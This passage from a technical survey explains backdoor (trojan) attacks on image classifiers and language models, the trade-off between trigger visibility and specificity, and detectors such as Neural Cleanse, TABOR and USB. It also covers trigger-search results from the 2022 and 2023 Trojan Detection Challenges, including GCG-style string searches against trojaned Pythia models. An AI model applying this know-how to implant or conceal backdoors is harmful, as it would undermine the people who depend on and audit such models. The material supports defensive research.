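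Every input inside the cap changes class. If inputs are spread evenly through the cap, the specificity loss is proportional to its volume. When the attacker moves x₀ a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the cap's height only has to be (1 − z)h.

The volume shrinks much faster than the height. If the cap is shallow, meaning that h is much smaller than r, the radius of its base is about √(2rh). In a space with d dimensions, the base has d − 1 dimensions, so its size grows as h^((d−1)/2). Multiplying by the height gives

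volume ∝ h^((d−1)/2) × h = h^((d+1)/2)

and therefore

remaining share of the specificity loss = (1 − z)^((d+1)/2)

With d = 50, the exponent is 25.5. Moving the input 10% of the way leaves 0.9^25.5, or about 7%, of the volume. The attacker avoids about 93% of the specificity loss by accepting 10% of the fidelity loss. This benefit grows with the number of dimensions because lowering the cap also narrows its base in every direction.

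| Dimensions | Saving if the input moves 5% of the way | Saving if it moves 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 15% |
| 10 | 25% | 44% |
| 50 | 73% | 93% |

Pang and colleagues prove that the proportional saving exceeds the proportional change to the input for any z between 0 and 1, even if the cap is not shallow. The size of the saving depends on the cap's shape. In 50 dimensions, moving the input 10% of the way saves about 52% if the cap is a full half-sphere, compared with 93% if it is shallow.

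### How well the assumptions hold

Choosing d = 50 makes the effect visible on a graph, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, at which the formula implies that moving the input 1% of the way would remove practically all of the specificity loss. The measured trade-off was far less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a fidelity loss of 0.63 went with a specificity loss of 0.1, which requires an exponent of about 2.3. The GTSRB result requires about 12.7. In the formula, these exponents correspond to roughly 4 and 24 dimensions. These estimates are rough because each uses only one reported point, and because the experiments measured the largest change to any value while the derivation uses Euclidean distance.

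The assumption of even density probably explains much of the gap. Specificity loss is measured on real images, which don't fill the space of possible pixel values. Salvatore and colleagues found that natural images of one CIFAR-10 class fill about 10 dimensions by their measure. That would give an exponent of 5.5, between the two values above. Density could also vary within the cap. If real images are more common near x₀ than near the original boundary, pulling the cap back from x₀ would reduce specificity loss more than the formula predicts.

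The flat boundary matters less than it might seem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that boundaries near natural images do bend, often in shared directions. Suppose the original boundary already curves towards x₀ with radius R, and the tampered one curves more sharply with radius r. For a shallow bulge, the gap between them at a distance u from the centre is about

h − u²(1/(2r) − 1/(2R))

The gap closes at a value of u proportional to √h, as it does when the original boundary is flat. The volume is larger, but it still grows as h^((d+1)/2), so the proportional saving is unchanged. This does not hold if, in some direction, the network cannot bend the new boundary more sharply than the old one.

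The assumption that the tampered boundary forms the tightest possible cap is harder to justify, because training lowers a loss on examples and does not directly minimise the volume of the changed region. A real network might change its answers in an irregular region, or in several places far from x₀. Pang and colleagues did not measure the shape of the changed regions, so their experiments are stronger evidence that a favourable exchange exists than that this explanation of it is correct.

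A change to the model can also be measured by its size, as well as by its specificity. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to a network's weights that produces a given change in its output. They apply the result to trojans that become active when the model is compressed, and prove how much compression such a trojan needs at a minimum. An attack that changes the weights only slightly may still have poor specificity, because a small change can affect many clean inputs.

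### From one image to a shared trigger

The cap describes the change needed to misclassify one image. A trigger adds the same pattern to every image, but it moves some images further towards the target class than others. In the earlier example of an optimised trigger, the pattern supplied 6 of the 8 points needed to change the prediction (z = 0.75). For another image, the same pattern might supply only 1 point.

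This unevenness can undo most of the benefit. In the 50-dimensional example, if the trigger moves every image 10% of the way to the boundary, 7% of the specificity loss remains. If it instead moves half of the images 20% of the way and the other half not at all, the average movement is still 10%, but about 50% of the loss remains, nearly all of it from the images that the trigger doesn't move.

That calculation gives each image its own bulge, so it may overestimate how much the model must change to implement a trojan. A model can learn a single response to the trigger and apply it to all images, so the changes needed for each image need not add up. The single-image result therefore can't show whether the exchange rate between input changes and model changes is high or low for a shared trigger.

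Pang and colleagues tested joint optimisation on shared triggers. They compared the attack by Liu and co-workers, which designs the trigger before training the model, with a version that adjusts the two together. With triggers of the same size and transparency, the joint version's ASR was 39 percentage points higher in one comparison on GTSRB and 36 points higher in one on CIFAR-10. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang and colleagues found that a jointly optimised trigger outperformed a fixed one by more than 60 points when both were 90% transparent. Fitting the trigger and the model to each other therefore helps with shared triggers too. But these comparisons measure success at a fixed level of trigger visibility, so they don't show how much specificity an attacker gains by making the trigger more visible.

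*TrojanZoo* also reports a later test of the trade-off between success and specificity. Pang and colleagues varied the share of training images with the trigger and plotted ASR against the fall in clean accuracy for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, rescaling both quantities to run from 0 to 1. For every attack, ASR rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so most of the available success came with a small part of the fall in clean accuracy.

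The area under such a curve would be 0.5 if the exchange rate were constant. Pang and colleagues report areas from 0.837 to 0.966 in the 2020 version of the study. They describe a smaller area as a stronger effect and say the jointly optimised attack has the smallest, but in their graph that attack has the largest, 0.966. The graph is probably right, since a steep early rise in ASR produces a large area.

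The rescaling makes these areas hard to interpret. With the same trigger size and transparency, one attack that places its trigger at random positions had an ASR of 11.5%, close to chance for ten classes. Its area was 0.852, the same as for the attack of Gu and colleagues, whose ASR was 72.4%. Because each curve is rescaled between its own lowest and highest values, it can bend sharply even if the attack's highest ASR is low. The test also kept the trigger's size and transparency fixed, so it does not measure the trade-off between fidelity and specificity.

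### Theories of a shared trigger

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a trigger that adds the same vector η to every input. Its theory suggests a different reason why a more visible trigger improves specificity. The model has to give different answers for clean and triggered inputs, so it makes mistakes where the two groups overlap, and a longer η reduces the overlap by moving them apart.

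They prove upper limits on the tampered model's error on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. Each limit has one term for ordinary learning error and one for overlap. The overlap term depends on the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the length of the trigger η from its class average, measured along η. If the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in that direction, this probability is 4.6% for a trigger of length 8σ and 0.27% for one of length 12σ, so making the trigger 50% longer divides the probability by about 17. The trade-off is again disproportionate, but here it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

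Their experiments found an effect in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, they made a square trigger more visible by raising its brightness value from 15 to 30 on a 0-to-255 scale. Specificity improved, with accuracy on clean images rising from 90% to 93%. Attack success also improved, with the model giving the attacker's label to 99% of images with the trigger, up from 87%.

The theory also shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid any noticeable loss of fidelity or of specificity on clean inputs. The best direction for a trigger of fixed length is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger along it is enough, given sufficient data and a model flexible enough to learn the difference. The tampering then changes the model's answers only in a part of the input space where clean data never occur.

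This result seems to favour a pattern unrelated to the target class over a universal perturbation, which already pushes images towards that class. But a deep network may respond strongly to a pattern in a direction where natural images hardly vary, and a universal perturbation that exploits this would have the advantages of both kinds of pattern. Wang and colleagues do not test universal perturbations, so whether these perturbations usually lie in such directions is an open question.

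In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) separate the trigger's strength in the training data from its strength at test time, which the other studies treat as one quantity. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned and kept the test-time strength fixed. As the strength in training increased, clean accuracy rose, while ASR rose to a peak and then fell.

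They derive the same pattern for linear classifiers. Let α be the trigger's strength in training and g(α) the weight that the trained model gives to the trigger's direction. For the squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, they show that approximately

g(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data and the training. A weak trigger leaves little trace, so g starts near zero. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a small weight to get them right. The maximum is at α = √(B/C). Beyond it, a trigger of fixed strength at test time has less and less effect, while the model's weights on the ordinary features recover towards their untampered values, which raises clean accuracy.

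Wang and colleagues found no such peak because their trigger has the same strength in training and in use, so a longer trigger also has a stronger effect at test time. Fidelity therefore has to be measured both in the training data and in the inputs to the finished model, because the trigger's strength may differ between them. Flynn and colleagues also confirm, both in theory and with the ResNet-18, that low-variance directions give the most effective triggers. They assume that the trigger is unrelated to the classes, which fits an arbitrary patch better than a universal perturbation aimed at a target class.

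### Triggers of a single pixel

The smallest trigger in *TrojanZoo* covers one pixel. Pang and colleagues tested it with seven attacks, limiting the fall in clean accuracy to 5 percentage points. ASR ranged from 77.7% to 100% and exceeded 95% for five of the attacks. They concluded that single-pixel universal perturbations often exist for trojaned models but not for clean ones, and took this as a sign that changes to the input and the model reinforce each other.

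Whether changing one pixel is a small change depends on how fidelity is measured. Pang and colleagues' single-image experiments measured the largest change to any colour value. The trigger is very large by that measure, because the triggers were fully opaque and could change a colour value across its whole range, about 32 times the customary limit of 8/255. In Euclidean length, changing all three colour values of one pixel by the full range gives √3, or about 1.73 on a scale where full brightness is 1, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives about 1.74. The single-pixel trigger looks far smaller by the number of altered pixels than by either norm.

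The attacks were also allowed to lower clean accuracy by up to 5 points, which is more than it fell in any of the single-image experiments when only the model was changed. The actual fall may have been much smaller, but *TrojanZoo* does not list it for each attack.

It is plausible that clean models have no single-pixel universal perturbation, but Pang and colleagues do not report testing their trigger pixels on clean models. Even that test would cover only the pixels they used. Showing that no such perturbation exists would require searching over positions and colours for the pixel that works best on each clean model.

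## Triggers found in clean models, and how detectors tell them from trojans

Researchers who search clean models for trigger-like patterns usually find some, and the strongest patterns work on more than 90% of images. A universal perturbation on a clean model might therefore seem equivalent to a trojan. Many detectors look for trojans by searching a model for triggers, so a natural vulnerability can cause a false alarm.

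### The "ghost" argument

Gao and colleagues called the universal patch a "ghost" trojan. They noted that an attacker can freely choose the trigger for a real trojan, and that such triggers usually have a higher ASR than universal patches.

The first difference doesn't always hold, because it depends on an option that trojan attackers don't always use. In the experiments with optimised triggers, a stand-in model determined the pattern, yet the victim's model still ended up with a trojan. An attack can also turn a "ghost" into a trojan. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the early attack by Liu and co-workers as finding a natural weakness in a model and then strengthening it by retraining.

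An arbitrary pattern that works as a trigger is better evidence of tampering than an optimised one, because a pattern chosen without reference to the model would rarely exploit a strong natural weakness.

Whether the second difference holds depends on how well the best patterns work on clean models.

### Natural vulnerabilities in ordinary models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, used 20 published trojan attacks as templates. For each kind of trigger, they searched clean models for a pattern of the same form that worked even though nobody had tampered with the model. A 2024 revision, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues), reports 315 such patterns in 54 models (40 for images and 14 for text), with at least one in every model. The 2022 version reports the same number of patterns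 but counts 56 models.

Their definition of a vulnerability ignores its origin. An accurate model f is vulnerable if a single transformation g makes it assign most images to the target class t while people still recognise the original object. No formula captures what people recognise, so in practice they limit the size of the change:

φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ δ

The function h converts an image into a form suited to the trigger type, φ measures the distance between the two converted images, and δ is the largest distance allowed. The distance is the number of changed pixels for a patch, and a distance between style features for a trigger that changes an image's style. By this definition, a sufficiently effective universal perturbation on a clean model is the same kind of vulnerability as a trojan.

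The table shows how well several kinds of pattern worked on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models.

| Pattern | Average ASR | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3% | 75.9% to 95.5% |
| Pattern blended over the whole image | 86.4% | 61.3% to 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5% to 94.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 31.5% | 18.9% to 46.4% |
| Half of another image mixed in | 99.95% | 99.9% to 100% |

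These rates somewhat overstate how well the attacks work. They are the highest that Tao and colleagues found after trying several target classes, so an attacker who needs one particular class may do worse. The test also included images already in the target class. Assuming the model kept classifying those correctly, the averages on the other images fall to about 87.0% for patches and about 23.9% for warping. The last row is weak evidence of a flaw in the models, since a person might also be unsure how to classify a picture that is half aeroplane.

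The gap between natural and implanted triggers is smaller than Gao and colleagues suggested. On VGG16, an ImageNet network, a natural trigger patch of about 22 × 22 pixels caused 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as its target class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, compared with 4.6% for an implanted trigger in another network.

Natural vulnerabilities seem to come largely from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the same dataset, and computed a patch for each. The patches had ASRs between 80.9% and 96.3% on the other two networks, and all three were mostly blue. The three training sets overlapped heavily, so this experiment does not show that the weakness would reappear with entirely new data.

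How well a patch transfers also depends on the design of the network it was computed on. A patch computed on a vision transformer had an ASR of 80.4% on that network and 72.4% on ResNet-50, but patches computed on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's patch contained recognisable features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels.

Some natural vulnerabilities involve ordinary objects. Researchers in the TrojAI programme give the example of a model that classifies buildings in satellite images. If schools in the training data often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, the model may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. Someone could then mislead the model by building a pitch on a military base. The pitch would work much like a trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the model.

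### Patches on clean and trojaned traffic-sign models

The TrojAI researchers also compared clean and trojaned models directly. The networks came from the programme's eleventh competition round and classified traffic signs placed on background scenes in 256 × 256 pixel images. Some triggers in that round were coloured polygons on the sign, and others were filters over the whole image. The programme had trained the networks, to varying degrees, to resist adversarial inputs.

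For each network, the researchers optimised patches to make it consistently misclassify images of signs from a randomly chosen source class. They placed patches of three sizes either in the top right corner of the background or on the sign. They made five attempts for each network and kind of patch, each from a different random starting point. The results were similar for clean and trojaned networks, though the average ASR was slightly lower on the trojaned ones.

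| Position | Size | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 48 × 48 pixels | Consistently high |
| Background | 32 × 32 pixels | Slightly lower, with more variation |
| Background | 16 × 16 pixels | Median usually below 20%, with a few high results |
| On the sign | 50–75% of its area | High, with more variation than the large background patch |
| On the sign | 35–50% of its area | Lower, with more variation |
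| On the sign | 5–15% of its area | Higher on average than the small background patch |

The largest background patches probably worked because the network treated them as the main sign in the picture, so they are poor evidence of a trigger-like weakness. The small patches on the sign are the fairest comparison because they match the polygon triggers in size and position.

To check whether any patch would work, the researchers replaced the optimised content with black, random noise or a sign from outside the network's list of classes. When the patch was in the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did far worse than an optimised patch. When the patch was on the sign in the image, black worked best of the three, perhaps because it hid part of that sign. The optimised patches always had the highest ASR, so their content mattered.

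A minority of the small and medium patches on signs worked exceptionally well, and only on trojaned networks. For the small patches with an ASR above 80%, the researchers compared the class each one produced with the target classes of the implanted triggers. Where the source class had an implanted trigger, 73% of the patches produced that trigger's target class, and most of these also looked similar to the trigger. Where the source class had no trigger, 18% produced the target class of some other implanted trigger.

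A search for natural weaknesses in a trojaned network often finds the trojan instead. The researchers excluded every patch that shared a source or target class with an implanted trigger. The remaining patches had similar attack success rates on clean and trojaned networks at every size and position. Trojaning had added responses to the implanted triggers without making the networks noticeably more vulnerable in general.

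The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities are less severe than implanted triggers, which worked almost 100% of the time. They gave 80% as the highest ASR for small patches on signs. As worded, this limit applies to patches that share a source or target class with an implanted trigger, which contradicts their own results because those patches included the ones with the highest ASR. They almost certainly meant the patches left after removing the recovered triggers.

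Even then, 80% may not be a strict maximum. If the 18% figure covers only patches with an ASR above 80%, the other 82% also exceeded that rate without matching any implanted trigger. The limit may instead refer to the median of the five attempts, which the researchers used in some graphs. The safer reading is that natural patches were seldom as reliable as implanted triggers.

Tao and colleagues' strongest patches had attack success rates above 80%, but their test was easier. They reported the best of several target classes on ordinary test images, while the TrojAI patches had to work in simulated rain and fog. Together, the two experiments support a weaker version of the second difference. Some universal patches work very well on clean models, but an attacker who can tamper with the model can make a trigger reliable under conditions where natural patches often fail.

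### How trigger inversion works

Neural Cleanse, a detector published in 2019, turned the search for triggers into a test for trojans. It takes a small set of clean images and considers each class in turn as a possible target. For a class t, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the original image the pattern replaces:

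x′ = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ p

The symbol ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The search adjusts m and p to minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first term is low when the model f assigns the altered images to t. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the mask values, so it is lower for smaller triggers.

The detector then compares the sizes of the masks. In a clean model, changing the classification of images to any given class should require a fairly large change to the images. In a trojaned model, the implanted trigger makes a smaller change sufficient for the target class, so that class's mask should be much smaller than the others. Neural Cleanse divides a mask's distance from the median size by the typical deviation and flags the model if the result exceeds 2.

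The search does not always find the smallest trigger. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues attribute this to multiplying m and p, which makes the search likely to stop at a solution that small adjustments cannot improve. Neural Cleanse also tends to change many pixels slightly, and removing those changes lowers the ASR. On clean ImageNet models, shrinking the image to 96% of its size or rotating it by 2° reduced the ASR of most Neural Cleanse triggers to almost zero.

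Their own method drops the mask and directly penalises the number of changed pixels. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, it found a small trigger for each of the 90 pairs of source and target classes, changing between 22 and 75 of the 1,024 pixels. Its ASR averaged 78.2% and never fell below 61%, while Neural Cleanse averaged 65.5%.

The same study suggests that patches are a more serious natural vulnerability than faint perturbations, at least for attacks with a chosen target. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, universal perturbations limited to 8/255 had an ASR of 0% to 14%. The new method's triggers, which changed 432 to 822 pixels with no limit on the size of each change, reached 54% to 72%. Tao and colleagues used only 50 images to compute each pattern, and a larger sample might have made the faint perturbations more effective.

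A better search finds smaller triggers in clean models as well as in trojaned ones, so it improves detection only if the gap between implanted and natural triggers grows. On 300 TrojAI models, replacing the search in a leading detector with the new method raised its accuracy by about 2%, from just under 90%.

### Universal perturbations as a test for trojans

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) start the search from a universal perturbation instead of a random pattern. Their detector, USB, adapts the 2016 procedure to compute a targeted perturbation for each class from a few hundred clean images. It then refines each perturbation to change fewer pixels and leave the image looking similar. USB flags the model if one class needs a much smaller perturbation than the others.

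In one trojaned CIFAR-10 network, the perturbation for the attacker's target class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other nine classes. Xu and colleagues say the target-class perturbation is smaller because it exploits the shortcut created by the trojan. In effect, computing a universal perturbation on a trojaned model tends to recover something like the trigger.

They tested three detectors on 240 models, of which 175 had trojans. The table shows how many trojaned models each detector flagged.

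| Trojaned models | Number | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch triggers | 100 | 93 | 92 | 98 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patch triggers | 45 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, patches from a stronger attack | 15 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, a different trigger for each image | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **175** | **148** | **143** | **171** |

The paper's conclusion gives USB's result as 157 out of 160. The detailed results match this figure if one group of 15 models, of which USB detected 14, is left out, so the conclusion may have been written before that group was tested.

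More than half of USB's lead over Neural Cleanse comes from the last group of 15 models. The patterns USB recovered for these models had an average size of 0.13, compared with 10 to 12 for the other trojaned CIFAR-10 models. Neural Cleanse's patterns had an average size of 0.0, so they changed practically nothing. Patterns this small are hardly usable as triggers, so it's unclear what the detectors measured.

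Neither USB nor Neural Cleanse raised any false alarms on the 65 clean models. But all 65 were CIFAR-10 models, so the experiment did not test for false alarms on ImageNet.

The method assumes that clean classes do not have unusually small universal perturbations. This assumption fails only when one class in a clean model is far easier to reach than the rest, because a detector compares the smallest patterns it can find for different classes of the same model. The VGG16 patch that covered 0.9% of the image does not refute the assumption, although it was smaller than the implanted trigger used for comparison. A detector never compares a natural patch with the attacker's trigger, and the smallest pattern that activates a trojan may be much smaller than that trigger.

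### Why clean models cause false alarms

Trigger inversion returns a pattern for any class in any network, because the search always stops somewhere. Guo and colleagues examined the patterns that Neural Cleanse's search produced for a clean and a trojaned traffic-sign classifier. Many of the false triggers were very large or scattered across the image. Others were compact but hid the sign that the model was supposed to classify.

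Their detector, TABOR, adds four penalties to the search:

- a penalty for large patterns
- a penalty for scattered patterns
- a penalty if the model fails to recognise the image after the patterned area is blanked out
- a penalty if the model does not assign the pattern to the target class when it appears on its own

The third penalty removes patterns that work by hiding the object, and the fourth trims parts of a pattern that contribute nothing. TABOR then scores the remaining patterns on similar criteria and looks for outliers.

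These penalties depend on assumptions about attackers. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of an image, reasoning that a trigger in the middle might also hide the object from people. The polygon triggers in TrojAI's eleventh round were on the signs, so the third penalty could have counted against real triggers. In tests by Xu and colleagues, TABOR detected slightly fewer trojans than Neural Cleanse and raised the only false alarm on a clean model.

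In *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues judge a pattern by which of the model's internal features it changes, instead of by its size or position. Suppose trigger inversion finds a pattern that makes a model classify cats as birds. The pattern is probably natural if it adds the features that normally distinguish birds from cats, and probably an implanted trigger if it changes the classification through unrelated features.

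To make this comparison, the method looks at the features that the network computes in one of its inner layers. It first finds the smallest set of features that separates ordinary cats from ordinary birds. Swapping these features between a cat image and a bird image must also swap the model's answers. It then finds the smallest set that separates ordinary cats from cats with the pattern added. The two results are masks, M₁ and M₂, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The method treats the pattern as natural if the masks overlap enough:

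Σ min(M₁ᵢ, M₂ᵢ) > β · min(Σ M₁ᵢ, Σ M₂ᵢ)

The left side measures the overlap between the masks, which must exceed a share β of the smaller mask. If it does not, a second check tests whether each set of features can substitute for the other.

The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can make the model classify a cat as a bird by suppressing cat features without adding any bird features. A test that checked only for added bird features would wrongly flag such a pattern as an implanted trigger.

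On models from three TrojAI rounds, the method removed 78% to 100% of another detector's false alarms but increased the number of missed trojans by 0% to 30%. The table shows the effect on the competition's test models. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers, so lower values are better. A detector that gave every model a 50% probability of being trojaned would score 0.693.

| TrojAI round | Cross-entropy, original detector | Cross-entropy, with the new method | ROC-AUC, original detector | ROC-AUC, with the new method |
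|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.324 | 0.736 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.322 | 0.549 | 0.902 |

In round 4, the original detector did worse than one that always output 50%, so the method turned a useless detector into a fairly good one.

Natural triggers are harder to tell from trojans when the trigger consists of features of the target class. Liu and colleagues cut pieces of different sizes from a picture of a dog and added them to other images. On clean CIFAR-10 models, these pieces had an ASR of 39% to 70% with "dog" as the target. If an attacker trained a model to respond to such a piece, the trigger would be both natural and implanted, which would make the method less reliable. Universal perturbations used as triggers may cause the same problem, since Park and colleagues found fragments of the target class in them.

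Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm depends on what the user is looking for. Guo and colleagues treated natural triggers as errors because they wanted to find deliberate tampering. In their study of downloaded models, Tao and colleagues wanted to find anything an attacker could exploit, so they criticized older detectors for missing natural triggers. Three of those detectors found 24, 53 and 65 natural triggers, while their own search found 315. Tao and colleagues also tried the method of Sun and colleagues on a clean ImageNet model, and its patches had an ASR of only about 2%, which is a good result for someone looking only for tampering.

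The TrojAI researchers examined the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misjudged. These models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and at most 3% in the other three. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset, out of 11 available. That dataset may have produced natural vulnerabilities, or the detectors may have handled it badly.

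The patch experiment used the eleventh round, in which only one of 108 clean models fell into this group. It can therefore show that natural vulnerabilities rarely misled detectors in that round, but not whether they caused the false alarms in other rounds.

### Detecting tampering without finding the trigger

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the best detectors did far better at recognising trojaned networks than at recovering their triggers. The organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, gave entrants 3,000 networks for the main task, half of them trojaned, trained on four image datasets. They made the trojans harder to detect than usual by starting from clean networks and keeping the trojaned ones similar to them. The table compares the winners with the best of the existing detectors they tested. ROC-AUC is multiplied by 100, so guessing would score 50.

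| Task | Measure | Best existing detector | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | ROC-AUC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Identify the target class | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Find the trigger's position and shape | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |

Neural Cleanse was the best existing detector on all three tasks. The other two detectors tested on the first task scored 62.9 and 63.4, while the second- and third-placed teams scored 99.96 and 99.5. Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true triggers divided by the total area that either covers. Because the organisers trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, a low overlap probably means the entrant missed the trigger rather than found another patch that works.

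The winning team on the first task calculated simple statistics from each layer's weights and trained a simple model on them to recognise trojaned networks. This worked well on three of the four datasets. Because the method doesn't search for triggers, a small natural patch can't mislead it as it misleads trigger inversion. Trojans also differ from universal perturbations in a way that doesn't depend on ASR, since inserting a trojan changes the weights and can leave traces in them, whereas computing a universal perturbation leaves the model unchanged.

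The near-perfect score is partly due to the competition's design. Entrants could train their detectors on many labelled networks of the same kinds as those in the test, but someone who downloads a single model usually has no such collection. The trojaned networks were also clean networks that had been trained further. The winning detector may have partly detected traces of that extra training, which could also appear when an honest developer adapts an existing network.

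Different detectors make different mistakes, so combining them can help. The TrojAI researchers combined detectors from several teams using random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. In round 3, a forest using 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, and one using only five of them did almost as well, at 0.149. Forests restricted to one team's detectors were worse by 0.08 to 0.23 on average.

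## Implanted and discovered triggers in language models

In a language model, the counterpart of a universal perturbation is a fixed string that changes the model's output when added to any prompt. Searching a trojaned model often turns up strings that work nearly as well as the implanted trigger but look nothing like it. Contests in 2023 and 2024 showed this clearly, because the organisers had implanted the triggers and could compare them with the strings entrants found.

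### Universal perturbations made of words

Wallace and co-workers introduced the method in 2019 in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a search for a short sequence that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when joined to any input. The resulting "triggers" are universal perturbations rather than trojan triggers, since they work on clean models. Wallace and co-workers used the method on text classification, reading comprehension and text generation, changing only the loss for each task.

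A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. A search over pixels can change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the attacker's loss, and many slight changes add up. A token can't change slightly. The search has to replace it with another token from a fixed vocabulary, whose embedding may be far away. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a candidate and g the gradient of the loss L at e, the search estimates the effect of the swap as

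L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

This estimate is reliable only when e′ is close to e, so later methods use it to shortlist strings, then run the model on them to see which actually lowers the loss.

Pixels are easier to search than text because the loss usually changes smoothly between a poor candidate and a good one. The number of candidates does not explain the difference, since images have vastly more. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10⁶⁷ strings of 15 tokens, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each.

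Text also has no obvious norm ball, so the two contests limited the length of the string instead, to between 5 and 50 tokens in 2023 and between 5 and 15 in 2024. This limits how much text an attacker adds, but not how odd the text looks.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika, Hendrycks and others, who had run the 2022 contest on image classifiers, held one for language models the following year. The contest's page on CodaLab describes a model with 1,000 trojans, each pairing a trigger with a target string that the model writes in response. Each of the 100 targets had ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and submitted 20 guesses at the triggers for each of the other 80. One track used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other a model with 6.9 billion, both from the openly available Pythia family.

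These triggers were complete prompts that did not need to be added to other text, so they were not universal in the sense of Wallace and co-workers.

The contest measured separately whether the guesses resembled the real triggers and whether they worked. Both measures rely on BLEU, a score for the similarity of two texts that researchers developed for machine translation:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

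Here pₙ is the share of runs of n consecutive words in one text that also occur in the other, wₙ is the weight given to runs of that length, and BP is a penalty for texts that are too short. Identical texts score 1.

For a target i, let Yᵢ be the set of real triggers and Xᵢ the set of guesses. The first measure is

Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) · Σ over y in Yᵢ of [ max over x in Xᵢ of BLEU(x, y) ]

The score is the similarity between each real trigger and its closest guess, averaged over the targets. Useless guesses don't lower this score, so varied guesses have a better chance of scoring well by luck.

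The second measure is the reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR. Let Gᵢ be the text that the model writes after the i-th guess, always choosing the most likely next token, and Tᵢ the target string. Over N guesses,

REASR = (1/N) · Σ BLEU(Gᵢ, Tᵢ)

This metric gives partial credit when the model writes only part of the target, whereas an ordinary ASR does not. The difference hardly matters for scores close to 1. The organisers ranked entrants by the average of Recall and REASR.

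The table gives the results Maloyan and colleagues list for the smaller model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a 2023 search method that can replace a token at any position in each step.

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Wallace and co-workers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, which searches for a prompt and an output together | 0.077 | 0.358 |
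| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not given |

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won this track, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that their strings produced all 80 targets on their own system. A small numerical discrepancy lowered their official score. No team in either track had a Recall above 17%, which is about what random sentences achieve, so the winners learned practically nothing about the real triggers from their working strings.

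Maloyan and colleagues say that a high REASR was relatively easy to achieve and that most participants came close to 100%. This can only be true of searches adapted to the task, because standard methods failed almost completely in their table. The organisers had trained the models to resist those methods, and the winners had to improve both the search and the loss it minimised.

### What the gap says about specificity to the trigger

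Specificity to the trigger was probably high against everyday prompts and very low against a capable search. Ordinary text would hardly ever make a model write one particular target, and even several searches designed to do so had a REASR below 0.07. Among the winning strings, the false activation rate was close to 100% and specificity close to zero, but the team had chosen those strings because they worked. Sun and colleagues found a smaller contrast of the same kind between random crops and hand-picked patches.

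The contest also scored strings only on the tampered model, with no clean model as a control. In another part of the competition, Straznickas and colleagues used the same kind of search to make a model without implanted trojans begin its answers with chosen words. Some of the strings they found in the trojan track may likewise have exploited a natural vulnerability, in which case they would be weak evidence of how specific the trojans were. Entrants could easily have checked this by running the strings on the original model, since they had its weights.

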